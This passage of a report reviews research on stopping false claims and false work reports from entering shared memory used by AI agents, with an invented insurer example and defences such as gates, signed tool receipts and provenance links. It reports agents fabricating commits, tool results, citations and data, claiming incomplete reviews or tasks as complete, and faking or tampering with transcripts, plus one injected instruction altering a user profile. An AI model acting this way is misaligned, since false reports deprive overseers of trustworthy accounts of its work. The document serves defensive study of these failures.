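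The most successful rule admitted a claim only if a current, authoritative source supported it (in this test, a register document rather than web text) and nothing contradicted it. With this rule, the consumer rarely gave a false answer, and it gave the true one only somewhat less often than with no gate. But the rule depended on sources being labelled correctly. When the researchers labelled a reworded copy of a false page as a register document, the consumer repeated the falsehood in 70% of cases, compared with none when the copy had the web label. The rule also kept out true facts that had no authoritative source, and the consumer never gave the true answer in cases that depended on earlier background.

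An insurer that used this rule would have to control who can set the document type label. If the intake system can set it, the system can file an invoice it invented as a garage document.

A language model can also act as the gate. Qwen admitted every claim. Claude admitted 47% of the false claims and 44% of the true ones, so it admitted fewer claims without separating true from false. Its consumer's false answers fell from 44% to 19%, but true answers also fell, from 73% to 40%. Llama admitted about a third of each kind, yet its consumer's true answers rose from 68% without a gate to 78%, and false answers fell from 47% to 22%. A model can help in some cases, but these results don't suggest that a stronger model makes a better gate.

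The hand-written rules may also leave useful information unused. On a separate set of 400 fixed cases, two small statistical models chose the prescribed action about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for the best hand-written rule. But a formula that counts independent sources set the prescribed action, so these figures measure agreement with the formula rather than with the truth. The statistical models also needed all of a case's evidence at once, which the gates in the running teams did not have.

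### What the second source looks like

Li and colleagues also tested whether the gates responded to the truth of a claim or to the form of its second source. They gave an agent a true or false document along with a word-for-word copy, a reworded copy, or an independent, agreeing statement with the register label. The table shows how many of ten cases of each kind ended with the claim in memory when the agents ran on Claude Opus 5.

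| Rule | Exact copy: false / true | Reworded copy: false / true | Independent statement: false / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 6 / 9 | 9 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| A cited source agrees | 6 / 8 | 8 / 9 | 9 / 9 |
| Claude decides | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 6 / 7 |
| Two separate sources agree | 0 / 0 | 6 / 10 | 8 / 10 |
| An authoritative source agrees | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 10 |
| Two sources agree, with copies known | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 8 |

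Some numbers in the first row are below ten because the agents did not always propose the claim. Under the stricter rules, the form of the second source usually affected whether a claim was admitted much more than whether the claim was true. The clearest exception is the two-source rule, which admitted ten true claims but only six false ones when the second source was a reworded copy.

The last row shows a version of the two-source rule that was given information no real gate would have about which documents were copies. It never counted a copy as a second source, but it rejected every copied claim, true or false. It also admitted nine false claims that had independent support, because two independent sources can both be wrong.

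The test's design made this result hard to avoid. The cases were fictional, so outside knowledge could not help, and a false register document looked the same as a true one. No rule that used only those documents could have reliably told them apart, though a gate that could query the register itself might have done so.

### What a reader does with a lone falsehood

When memory held a single false claim and no true claim beside it, the consumer repeated the false claim in 98% of 553 tests, with little difference between models. This is less surprising given that the instructions described the memory as vetted and told the consumer to use nothing else. But the insurer's payment system also reads only the claim file, so it adds no protection of its own.

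The consumer was much less likely to give only the false answer when the record also held a true claim. It did so in 15% of 160 tests and mentioned both values in another 46 tests. The models differed more here, with the false value appearing in 60% of Qwen's answers but only 16% of Claude's. With three or more false claims beside a true one, purely false answers rose to 42%, though in just 24 tests. In all these comparisons, an official document supported the true claim, as in the county board example.

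A check that rejects every claim contradicting the shared memory may reject a true one, which is a reason not to build it. If the insurer's file already contains the false £4,200 figure, adding the £3,100 figure gives the next reader a chance to notice the conflict.

The benchmark's memory also had functions for contesting, demoting and replacing entries, but none of the tested rules used them, and all 1,695 falsehoods that got in stayed there.

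### When agents could not repeat what they had read

Agents that read a falsehood in shared memory and write it back could make it look better supported. To prevent this, Li and colleagues reran 60 cases on Claude and Qwen with the agents unable to read the memory. The agents could still write to it, the gate admitted everything, and the consumer could still read the result.

Claude's agents went from 8.3 claims per case to 2.2, so about three quarters of their original claims resulted from reading the memory. Claims that named a shared entry as their basis dropped from 189 to zero. But the agents still wrote 27 falsehoods, compared with 28 before, and the consumer gave a false answer in 23% of cases, down from 27%. Qwen's agents wrote 33 falsehoods both times.

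The falsehoods came from the source documents, so they reached the memory whether or not the agents could read it. Li and colleagues conclude that the loop increases agreement with falsehoods already in the memory. Even this conclusion may be too strong for Claude. Its agents proposed about 0.5 false claims per case in both versions, so most of the extra claims did not state the falsehood as fact.

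An open gate gives no weight to agreement, so the loop could do more harm with a gate that counts supporters, but the researchers did not test that. The experiment also differs from AI Village, where agents invented new details about Heifer's approval as they passed the claim on.

### Asking a model the same question five times

In Li's benchmark, the falsehoods were already in the source documents. Agents also write false claims after misreading a sound document. Two months earlier, Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, had presented a gate for such errors. It works as follows:

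1. A model reads a text and extracts facts from it, one sentence each.
2. The gate asks a model to rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the text supports a fact, without using outside knowledge.
3. It asks the same question *K* times and averages the scores.
4. It stores the fact if the average reaches a threshold *τ*, and otherwise discards it.

In symbols, the gate stores a fact if

(*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *s*<sub>*K*</sub>) / *K* ≥ *τ*.

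Zhang and Li recommend five questions and a threshold of 0.7.

In their example, Alice graduated in 2012 according to the text, but the model extracts "Alice graduated in 2015". If the five scores for 2015 are 0, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0.2, the average is 0.06 and the gate discards the claim. If the scores for 2012 are 1, 1, 0.9, 1 and 1, the average is 0.98 and the gate stores that claim. A filter that favours new, recent or useful facts would treat the two years alike, so Zhang and Li argue that memory systems need a separate check for correctness.

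They tried the gate on three sets of facts, half of them false. MemContam has 1,000 correct and 1,000 false facts about five short texts. LoCoMo-Contam has 50 pairs of facts from ten long conversations, and MSC-Contam has 41 pairs from 20 shorter ones. To make the false fact in each of these pairs, a model changed one detail of the correct one, such as the country someone had moved from. The published results imply these error rates:

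| Model | MemContam: false accepted / correct rejected | LoCoMo-Contam: false accepted / correct rejected | MSC-Contam: false accepted / correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1% / 0% | 30% / 42% | 54% / 7% |
| Gemma4-31B | 4% / 0% | 14% / 40% | 34% / 7% |
| Llama4-Scout | 16% / 0% | 22% / 48% | 63% / 5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2% / 0% | 16% / 32% | 44% / 7% |

The threshold for Gemma and Scout varied with how full the memory was. With the fixed threshold of 0.7, Scout accepted about 0.3% of the false facts in MemContam.

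The MemContam results look excellent, but Zhang and Li describe them as an upper bound. The texts were short and clear, Qwen had generated the facts, and the method for falsifying them could just add "which is incorrect".

The conversations were much harder for the gate to check. In the long ones, it rejected between a third and a half of the correct claims. Zhang and Li attribute this to facts that people had only implied or had spread over many turns. For example, the gate gave a score of 0 to the true statement that Calvin went to a car show with his dad, because the stored text was a longer sentence about someone else's interest in engineering. In the shorter conversations, people stated facts more directly, and the gate rejected few correct claims but let in between a third and nearly two thirds of the false ones.

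Some of these false acceptances are debatable. For example, the test counted the claim that Melanie is into pottery as false, although the memory listed pottery among her hobbies. The original error was probably in a detail that the model left out when it extracted the fact.

However, both conversation tests gave the gate unusual help, because the researchers had already put the correct facts into the memory it checked new facts against. It still made all these errors, so it could do worse in ordinary use. If the memory held an earlier falsehood instead, the gate would tend to confirm the falsehood and reject the correction.

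### Errors that stay the same

Averaging several answers helps when a model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a false claim should score 0, but the model consistently overrates it by *b* and also makes a random error each time. Averaging *K* answers shrinks the random error roughly in proportion to 1/√*K* but leaves *b* unchanged. If *b* is 0.9, the claim will pass a threshold of 0.7 whether the gate averages five answers or five hundred.

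The tests fit this explanation. On MemContam with a fairly loose threshold, asking ten questions instead of one reduced the share of Qwen's memory that was false only from 6.9% to 5.6%. The extra questions made no difference for Gemma or Llama 3.3. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 had a larger effect, reducing Qwen's false share from 6.9% to 1.2%.

A faster version asks for a yes or no only once and reads the probability the model gives each answer. It takes 23 to 28 milliseconds per fact instead of 264 to 363. On MemContam it did at least as well as the five-question version, but it let in more false facts from the long conversations.

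Zhang and Li call consistency "a proxy for correctness". They accept that a model may approve a plausible but wrong claim every time it is asked, in which case repeated questions cannot expose the error. They recommend the gate for facts from documents and software tools, and warn that users may mistake filtered facts for verified ones.

### How falsehoods spread and what slows them

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a false claim can reach agents by several routes. The agents had private memories, exchanged messages and searched a shared collection of simulated web pages. Some had instructions to promote an invented claim, while the rest judged it for themselves. Acceptance among the rest was as high as 96%.

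Acceptance of the falsehood barely fell after the promoters stopped, because their articles and the other agents' memories remained. It also stayed high when the other agents could not publish articles. This fits Li's finding that breaking the write-back loop made little difference. In both experiments, the original false documents or articles remained a source of the falsehood.

Corrections made after a claim had spread cut acceptance from 84.4% to 27.8%. They worked better than precautions taken at the start, but those precautions were generic, so this result doesn't count against checking each claim on entry.

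*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) measures how fast false claims spread using the reproduction number from epidemiology, which here estimates how many further false claims each one leads to. False claims multiply if the number is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. In the paper's experiment, six agents answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds while reading each other's answers.

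When Jamshidi planted false claims, the reproduction number was 0.86 for agents connected in a ring, 1.13 when every agent heard from every other, and 1.21 when a few agents acted as hubs. A shared record probably resembles a hub more than a ring, because every agent reads from it.

Checking claims against outside evidence reduced the share of false claims the most of the three defences, from 11.8% to 8.9%. Giving less weight to unreliable agents reduced it to 9.7%, and excluding them reduced it to 10.4%. All three together reduced it to 7.2%. A biased checker did more damage than planted claims. When Jamshidi biased the checker towards accepting falsehoods, the share of false claims rose from 8.9% in the first round to 16.4% in the fifth.

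The ranking of these results is more useful than the exact numbers. Jamshidi calculates the reproduction number from modelled probabilities rather than by counting which agents adopted a claim. The reported value for runs without an attack is 0.34 in one table and 0.04 in another. The agents also exchanged messages instead of sharing a stored record.

Two studies looked at stored memory, though not at false facts. *Memory Contagion* (2026) found that in some systems a biased evaluator's preferences reached later agents through stored experiences, even when only 20% of those experiences were biased. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) found that toxic text spread most strongly along chains of agents and less where it branched out to many, and that planting it repeatedly strengthened the effect. Some of it still influenced agents through memories that a toxicity filter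 had passed as clean, so an entry can pass the check and still be harmful.

Deleting a false entry can undo some of the harm. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent that built towers from blocks had noted that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. After the researchers deleted every mention of this belief, the agent scored significantly higher for its tallest tower. But they had to find the belief first, and false beliefs varied between agents.

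## Demanding proof that reported work was done

When an agent enters a fact from a document, a checker can compare the entry with the document. But agents also report their own work, with entries such as "I ran the tests" or "I paid the garage", and the next agent often sees only the report. Such reports can be false. One agent in AI Village falsely claimed to have done dozens of tests. An organisation can ask for evidence that the agent could not have written itself.

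### Work that never happened

*Six ways our four-agent system tried to lie to itself* (Dutch AI Agents, 2026) describes four agents that shared a digital wallet and sent each other messages through a common database. One agent reported that it had written a file and saved it in Git, which stores each set of changes as a "commit" with its own identifier. It gave the identifier abc123def456, but neither the file nor the commit existed. The message included a note in Dutch that the commit was simulated, and four seconds later the agent admitted that it could not do the work.

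The agents now look for the file and look up the commit in Git before they accept such a report, which takes about ten seconds. They also reject identifiers that look like placeholders, such as those beginning with abc123, without looking them up. A similar check can catch invented post IDs on X with only five digits, since real ones have 19. Asking the agent to prove its claims only produced more detailed fabrications. This account comes from a single report by one of the agents, and the project's code repository is private.

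Language models also claim to have run calculations that they did not run. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, tested models on 436 problems and confirmed ten such cases. Eight came from two versions of ClimateGPT and two from Qwen-3.6-27B. The researchers found none from leading models, but they searched only for telltale wording in the responses, so they may have missed some.

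Ran and colleagues also found a subtler false report. A problem about smoke dispersal required a particular set of coefficients. GPT-5.5 used a different set in its code but claimed to have used the required one. Proof that the code ran would not have exposed the error, because the calculation did take place, so someone had to compare the code with the claim.

In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) list 28 incidents from four AI systems their group built for earth science. In one literature review, 7 of the 21 DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications) that an agent cited had never appeared in its search results. In other sessions, agents whose downloads had failed generated random numbers and labelled them as climate model output. The researchers warn against calculating rates from their list, because they collected the incidents to illustrate types of failure.

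*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents misreport their work. The researchers asked agents built on twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review every file in a folder. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The researchers chose demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates may overstate how often agents do this in ordinary work.

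*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 work reports (37%) from real coding sessions. In a separate set of disputed claims, the most common problem was overstated success.

Sharing the work among several agents does not solve this. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents, together they opened more files. But when they still missed some, the final report left this out in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

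### The agent's log and the final result

The software that runs an agent usually logs every tool call, so a checker can compare the agent's report with the log. Smyth and colleagues used this method to learn which files the agents had opened. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a case that such a comparison would catch easily. Gemini 3.1 Pro was assigned to clean up a Gmail account. It used up its query quota without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads.

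A language model can also compare reports with logs. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report, the log and instructions based on the types of false claim they had found. It scored 93% on a measure that accounts for both missed false reports and false alarms, about 13 percentage points higher than the same model given a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. The people who labelled the reports also relied on the logs, so the score doesn't measure whether the logs were complete.

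Models seem to do worse when they have to judge whether the whole task succeeded. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied simulated customer service tasks in which agents changed bookings or orders in a database. None of the AI judges scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The agents' confident closing messages misled them. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones might do better. But a program that looks up the booking in the database does not have to interpret the agent's message.

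Agents may also make fewer false reports when someone else can check their results. When airline agents failed a task, they claimed success 45% of the time, and retail agents did so 47% of the time. The figure was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani cautions that telecom was the only area tested where the customer could do this, so something else about it could explain the difference.

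A log is good evidence only if the agent cannot change it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Some agents had expected someone to inspect their transcripts and had tested ways to tamper with them.

### Receipts from the tool

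A tool can issue a signed receipt for the work it does. The signature is a string computed from the result and a secret key. An agent without the key cannot produce a valid signature for an invented result, or change a real result without invalidating its signature.

wshoffner.dev's *How Do You Keep Agents From Lying?* describes a trial with 78 agents. Each agent had to find a tool on a company's website, use it to reformat some data and return the raw response. The website signed each response together with the time, and a public page let anyone check a signature. The author accepted a claimed success only if the receipt passed three tests. The last column shows how they might work if the insurer's bank issued receipts for payments.

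| Test | False report it blocks | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| The signature is valid | An invented or altered response | The payment system makes up a bank confirmation |
| The time falls within the current round | A real receipt from earlier work | It submits the receipt for last month's payment |
| No other report has used the signature | One success reported several times | Two agents each claim the same payment |

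The author counted 53 successes, all with receipts that passed. This number does not show how many lies the tests caught, because the author does not report how many claimed successes failed them. The author says only that fewer claims failed than expected, since most agents that did not succeed admitted it. The post is one practitioner's account, and its results table covers only 40 successes in 56 trials, perhaps because it leaves out agents that had help.

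The receipts also confirmed a success that the author might otherwise have rejected. One agent reported making only one request, although the task needed at least two, and it garbled the website's response when copying it. The signed data in its report still passed the test, so the agent had used the tool.

But this kind of receipt does not show which agent did the work. If one agent gave its receipt to another and did not submit a report itself, the second agent would pass all three tests. The checker could prevent this by giving each agent a random number for its task, which the tool would include in the signed data.

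The trial also had no test for claims that something did not exist. In one round, the website's tool was at an unusual address, and five of eight agents reported that the site had no such tool. The author says failures need no checking because they come without a receipt. In a shared record, however, a false claim that the site has no such tool could stop other agents from looking for it.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a system that covers these claims too. The software that runs the agent, rather than each tool, signs a receipt for every tool call. The receipt includes the tool's name, the number of results, key facts from the output, and hashes of the input and output. The agent has to cite a receipt for each claim. If it says it found no emails from the garage and the receipt records three, the software flags the claim.

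Basu tested the system on 1,200 responses with planted errors and 600 without. It caught 94.2% of claims about tool calls that never happened, 91.3% of false claims to have found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. It was weaker on guesses presented as facts (82.3%) and on sources the agent had never opened (78.4%). It raised false alarms on 4% of the responses without errors. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the test had the same number of each of the six types of error, and their detection rates average 87%. The responses were artificial, so real errors could be harder to catch.

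Basu says that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the published formula includes neither that number nor the key facts. A checker would need to work both out again from the tool's original output, or the software would need to sign them too.

A valid signature does not show that the tool worked correctly. In one of Kuznetsov and colleagues' systems, a software change broke the literature search. The system recorded the crash as a search with no results, and the agents reported that there were no relevant documents. Basu's receipts would have confirmed this false report, so tools need to distinguish between "no results" and "search failed". Receipts can also make unfinished work look productive. In another session, an agent downloaded the same temperature data five times and calculated nothing from it, but it would have had five valid receipts for the downloads.

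In Basu's design, anyone with the key to check a receipt could also forge one. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) instead uses pairs of keys, one to sign and one to check, so an organisation can let agents check receipts without letting them create any. The signing software also has no function for signing a model's own text or text from an untrusted tool, so an agent can't use it to get a signature for a claim like "I have paid the garage".

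### Citations the agent never retrieved

Software can check citations in a similar way by comparing the identifiers in a report with those in the agent's search results. Kuznetsov and colleagues now do this for every DOI. The check would have flagged all seven unsupported citations without anyone having to assess the papers' content.

Comparing citations with the agent's results is stricter than checking whether a DOI exists. A model may cite a real paper it remembers from training without having looked it up. A DOI search would find the paper, but the comparison would flag it. That makes sense for a literature review, where a citation implies that the agent consulted the paper.

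A paper still passes the comparison if it appeared in the results but the agent never opened it, or if it does not support the claim. A checker has to read the paper to catch those errors. A real identifier can also refer to the wrong thing. One of the group's systems searched for an ice core from Antarctica but chose one from Greenland.

Without a reliable record of what the agent retrieved, the checker can open each cited web address itself. Basu recommends this for agents whose tool calls the software cannot monitor. This method is slower, and it can wrongly flag a genuine citation if the page has changed or the site blocks the request.

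### Repeating the work

A checker can also repeat the task and compare the results. This works best when the same input always gives the same output, as with a sum or a count from an unchanged file. Language models usually word their answers differently each time, so the checker has to decide how much difference to allow.

Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, tested this with a system that used Claude Sonnet 5 to answer factual questions. To check an answer, the system asked the model the same question up to five more times. It then measured the difference in meaning between the original answer and each new one, using a small language model that turns texts into lists of numbers. A distance near 0 means two texts are very similar. The main test accepted an answer if its median distance from the new answers was at most 0.608.

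The table shows how many verdicts were correct, meaning that honest answers were accepted and the others were rejected. The "adjusted limit" column applies a stricter rule to the same five new answers.

| Answer submitted | 1 repeat | 3 repeats | 5 repeats | 5 repeats, adjusted limit | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 15/15 | 15/15 | 15/15 | 15/15 | 0.088 |
| Copied from a different question | 14/14 | 14/14 | 14/14 | 13/14 | 0.967 |
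| Fabricated for the same question | 3/29 | 3/29 | 2/29 | 19/29 | 0.240 |
| Fabricated to get past the main test | 3/15 | 2/15 | 2/15 | 8/15 | 0.181 |
| Fabricated to get past the adjusted limit | 0/15 | 0/15 | 0/15 | 11/15 | 0.255 |

The main test rejected every answer to a different question, but with five repeats it accepted 27 of the 29 fabricated answers to the right question. One fabricated answer reversed the order of two Civil War battles and gave the wrong dates. Its distance from a correct answer was only 0.115, because both texts were about the same battles. The measure depends mainly on a text's subject, which hardly changes when a fact is reversed.

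More repeats did not help, for the same reason that ConsistencyGate could not correct a steady bias by repeating its question. The limit was too loose for this job because Alimoğlu had set it by comparing honest answers with answers to different questions, which are much easier to tell apart.

The adjusted rule sets a limit for each question according to how much the new answers differ from each other. It accepts the original answer if

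median distance from the new answers ≤ *μ* + *σ*,

where *μ* is the average distance between pairs of new answers and *σ* is the standard deviation of those distances. If *μ* were 0.10 and *σ* were 0.05, the limit would be 0.15. An answer at 0.24, typical of the fabrications, would fail, but the reversed battles would still pass. They also passed the adjusted rule in the actual test.

The best fixed limit that accepted every honest answer would have caught 9 of the 29 fabrications, compared with 19 for the adjusted rule. However, the adjusted rule needs enough repeats, because with three it rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers. Alimoğlu calculated most of the rule's results in the table afterwards from stored answers, but the rule was already running in the trials of fabrications designed to get past it. Alimoğlu has not yet used the rule in a working system.

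An organisation could improve on both rules by comparing each important fact separately. If two agents read the same garage quote, a program can check that both entered £3,100, however they worded the rest. For the battles, it could compare the dates and the order.

Repetition has other weaknesses. In an early run of Alimoğlu's system, two honest answers to the same question were 0.95 apart because the software had picked up settings from the computer it ran on. The check would have rejected honest work until the settings were the same. It can also accept a wrong answer, because a repeated calculation will contain the same bug as the original. A matching result doesn't prove that the agent did the work, since it could have guessed correctly.

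### What kinds of work allow proof

| Work | Available proof | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code change | Look up the commit and run the tests again | Whether the tests cover what the agent claimed |
| Calculation | Have a separate program run the code | Whether the method was right |
| Database query | A receipt, or the same query on the same version of the data | Whether it was the right query |
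| Payment or email | A receipt from the bank or mail server | Whether the payment was due or the message was true |
| Document review | A log of the files the agent opened | Whether the agent noticed what mattered |
| Summary or judgement | Receipts for the documents the agent read | Whether the conclusion is sound |

For calculations, Ran and colleagues have the model write a function, which a separate program runs. Only the program's output counts as the answer, so there is no need to trust the model's account of the calculation.

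The insurer cannot check a payment by making it again, so it needs the bank's receipt or the entry in its bank account. A database query is safe to repeat, but an honest answer may look false if the data have changed since the agent's query. The checker therefore needs the version of the data that the agent used.

Summaries and judgements are the hardest work to prove. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, the agent missed 32% of the planted defects even in runs where it opened every file, and 58% in runs where it falsely claimed a complete review. Proof that an agent opened the files is therefore useful, but it doesn't show that the agent found the problems in them.

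Receipts also don't cover work that the agent left out. *AgentDecept* describes a task in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add some items to a Spotify account and remove others. It made the additions, gave up on the removals and marked the task as complete. Its report mentioned only the additions. Every receipt for them could have been valid, so a checker would have to start from the original request and look for proof of each step to find the gap.

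## Recording sources, rejections and withdrawals

A receipt can prove that an agent searched a mailbox, but other agents may rely on the resulting entry months later, when nobody looks at the receipt. If the entry doesn't show where it came from, those agents can't tell whether it is based on a document or a guess. In AI Village, o3's placeholders probably came to be treated as facts this way. An organisation can store each entry's source with it and keep a record of the claims its checks rejected and the accepted claims that later proved false.

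*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) sets out rules for an agent that keeps notes about itself and its user between sessions. Most of these rules would also suit a shared record. In the paper's example, a hidden instruction in a document claims that the user prefers public disclosure. A background summary turns this claim into a line in the user's profile, and in a later session the agent tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

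### Labelling what each entry is

He and Yu give every entry one of nine labels. The table shows the labels most useful to the insurer in the earlier invented example.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A device or program captured the event directly | The mail server logged an email from the garage |
| Attributed report | An identified person or organisation stated it | The garage quoted £3,100 |
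| Derivation | A program worked it out from other entries | After the customer's £250 excess, the insurer owes £2,850 |
| Interpretation | A model's reading of a report | The quote covers only the front wing |
| Hypothesis | A guess, marked as one | The garage has probably sent an invoice by now |

The garage's email can support the attributed report that the garage quoted £3,100, but not an observation that the repair costs £3,100, because nobody at the insurer observed the cost.

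When an agent draws a conclusion from an entry, the software creates a new entry linked to the old one, which stays unchanged. A model's guess can lead to a new entry labelled as a hypothesis, but never to an observation or an attributed report. If *D* is the set of entries that a new entry *v* depends on, the rule is:

if any entry in *D* is a guess or otherwise unverified, *v* cannot be an observation or an attributed report.

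Rewording or summarising the guess makes no difference, because the link remains. The rule doesn't stop a guess from supporting an interpretation or what He and Yu call a recorded belief, so the organisation has to decide whether to allow that.

The rule also depends on the links, so it cannot act if the insurer's intake system enters its invented invoice as a new document, which has no links. He and Yu therefore add a check on every new original entry. For an attributed report, the software has to confirm who sent the message, through which channel and with what content. The intake system's entry would fail this check because the garage never sent an invoice. However, the program that He and Yu tested does not include the check, so it is still untested.

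### Counting original sources

Several entries can agree because they all come from one document. To detect this, He and Yu trace each claim back through its links to the original sources, meaning entries that depend on no other entry. The organisation decides which of these it recognises. If *R*(*u*) and *R*(*v*) are the recognised original sources behind claims *u* and *v*, the claims are independent if

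*R*(*u*) ≠ ∅, *R*(*v*) ≠ ∅ and *R*(*u*) ∩ *R*(*v*) = ∅.

Two claims count as independent only if each traces back to at least one recognised original source and they have no such source in common. If claims didn't need a source, two guesses would count as independent because they would have no sources in common.

Suppose three agents each summarise the garage's quote, *q*, and all report £3,100. Every summary has the same set of original sources, {*q*}, so the summaries are not independent and count as one source. An entry based only on the garage's ledger, *l*, has the set {*l*} and would corroborate any of the summaries. If the agents had recorded that one of Failure-First's two matching files came from the other, the test would also have shown that neither file was evidence for the other.

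Summaries that share even one source fail the test. If one agent read both the quote and the ledger, its summary has the source set {*q*, *l*}. It doesn't corroborate the other summaries because it shares *q* with them, even though it also draws on the ledger.

In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, a gate that compared wording often counted a reworded copy as a second source. Tracing links avoids this mistake only if the record shows that one text came from the other. Two web pages that copied the same press release may enter the record as separate originals. The garage's ledger and its email also count as separate sources, although one typing error at the garage could have affected both. An insurer worried about this could treat everything from the garage as one source.

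### Twenty-four hand-written cases

He and Yu wrote 24 test cases. Releasing the claim without qualification would have been unsafe in 19 of them, and the claim was sound in the other five. The unsafe claims included an expired permission, a preference that the user had since corrected and a simulated event presented as an observation. Some cases required two independent sources.

| Rule | Unsafe claims released | Sound claims released |
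|---|---|---|
| Accept anything stored or supplied by the model | 19 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Check source tags | 18 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Full set of rules | 0 of 19 | 5 of 5 |

The full rules blocked 17 of the unsafe claims. In the other two cases, accepted entries contradicted each other, and the program reported the conflict instead of choosing an answer.

These results show that the program follows its specification, but not how well it would work in practice. He and Yu wrote the rules, the cases and the correct answers, and they did not test any language model end to end. The program received ready-made claims and a list of each claim's original sources. In real use, a model would have to find the claims in ordinary text, and the software would have to trace their sources through the links. The simpler rules were also weak comparisons, since one checked nothing and the other stopped only one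 claim. A rule that required two sources and checked expiry dates would have been a stronger one.

### Withdrawing a claim that proves false

Suppose the insurer accepts the £4,200 invoice and discovers a week later that it is false. He and Yu would keep the original entry and add a notice that withdraws the invoice. The software then follows the links to every entry that depends on the invoice, directly or through other entries, and checks each one again. Deleting the original entry would leave everything that other systems had built on it in place.

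An entry keeps its support if at least one complete set of its sources is still good enough and contains nothing withdrawn. In symbols, if each *D* is a complete set of sources that could support *v*, then

*v* is still supported ⇔ some *D* satisfies the policy and contains no withdrawn entry.

| Entry | Recorded support | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer owes £3,950 | The invoice and the £250 excess | Loses its support |
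| The insurer has reserved £3,950 for the claim | The amount owed | The reserve needs recalculating |
| The car was at the garage | The invoice, or the customer's message | Keeps its support |

The links have to record whether a claim needs all of its sources or only some of them. The amount owed needed both the invoice and the excess, so it fails if either is withdrawn. The car's location had two alternative sources, so one is enough unless the insurer's policy requires both. One of the 24 cases tested this with a claim that had three independent sources and needed two. The claim remained supported after one source was withdrawn.

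An entry that loses its support may still be true, but nobody should rely on it until someone has checked it again. The insurer also has to deal with effects outside the record. If it has already written to tell the customer that it will pay £3,950, it has to correct that letter as well as the file.

A claim that was true but is now out of date should be replaced rather than withdrawn as false. When a customer moves house, the new address replaces the old one for current use, but the old one remains in the history. Withdrawing the old address would cause unnecessary checks of letters that the insurer correctly sent there. He and Yu also provide for sources that an organisation has to erase, such as personal data. A marker replaces the erased source, so entries that relied on it can be checked again.

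Finding the affected entries should be quick. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes experimental software that records what agents do and how their outputs depend on each other. In a record with 10 million links, 99% of searches up to five links deep finished within 45.5 milliseconds. With 100 million links, the figure was 167.9 milliseconds, though that test used only 30 searches.

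Recording the right links is probably harder. If agents list their own sources, they may leave some out. The software could instead link each entry to everything the agent had read, but then withdrawing one claim might flag most of the agent's later work. Links also don't cover an agent's private notes. In AI Village, the claim that Heifer had validated the benefits tool stayed in several agents' notes, and withdrawing it from the shared record would not have removed it there.

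### Keeping rejected claims

Rejected claims are worth storing because agents often submit the same claim again, as they did in the tests by Li and colleagues. A gate with access to earlier rejections could detect a repeat and require new evidence.

An organisation also needs to keep its rejected claims so that it can compare a sample with primary sources and learn how often its checks reject sound claims. Waites could not have done this fully for his engine, because many of its projects had no recorded verdict from the Corroborator.

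He and Yu's audit trail has an entry for each statement that the software releases, but they don't require one for a statement that it blocks. Details of a failed check are optional unless the organisation's policy requires them. The audit trail could therefore omit all 17 claims that the software blocked in their test.

Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, describe a protocol that keeps the results of failed checks. Claims that AI helped to produce must pass six checks before publication, covering matters such as the evidence, the analysis and a person's approval of the exact text. Each check returns a pass, a specific counterexample or a specific point that it could not verify. Anything except a pass blocks publication, however strong the results of the other checks. Other people can inspect a failed result but cannot use it to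 authorise publication.

A counterexample and an unverified point call for different next steps. If the garage's complete ledger shows no invoice, the insurer has good evidence that the claim is false, but if the ledger was offline, the insurer should try again later.

Tiltack and colleagues also describe a failure in which every document is authentic but the documents don't match. A person approves a claim, someone edits it, and the evidence and approval still refer to the old version. A rejection can go out of date in the same way, so its entry has to identify the exact claim the checker judged.

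| Field | Example | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "The garage invoiced £4,200", version 2, with its hash | Shows exactly what the checker judged |
| System | The intake system | Reveals whether one system causes many rejections |
| Evidence consulted | The garage's ledger and the insurer's mailbox, as of 14:10 on 6 March | Lets someone repeat the check |
| Reason | Neither source contains an invoice | Separates a false claim from an unverified one |
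| Checker | The ledger comparison program, version 3 | Helps to find other decisions if the program has a fault |
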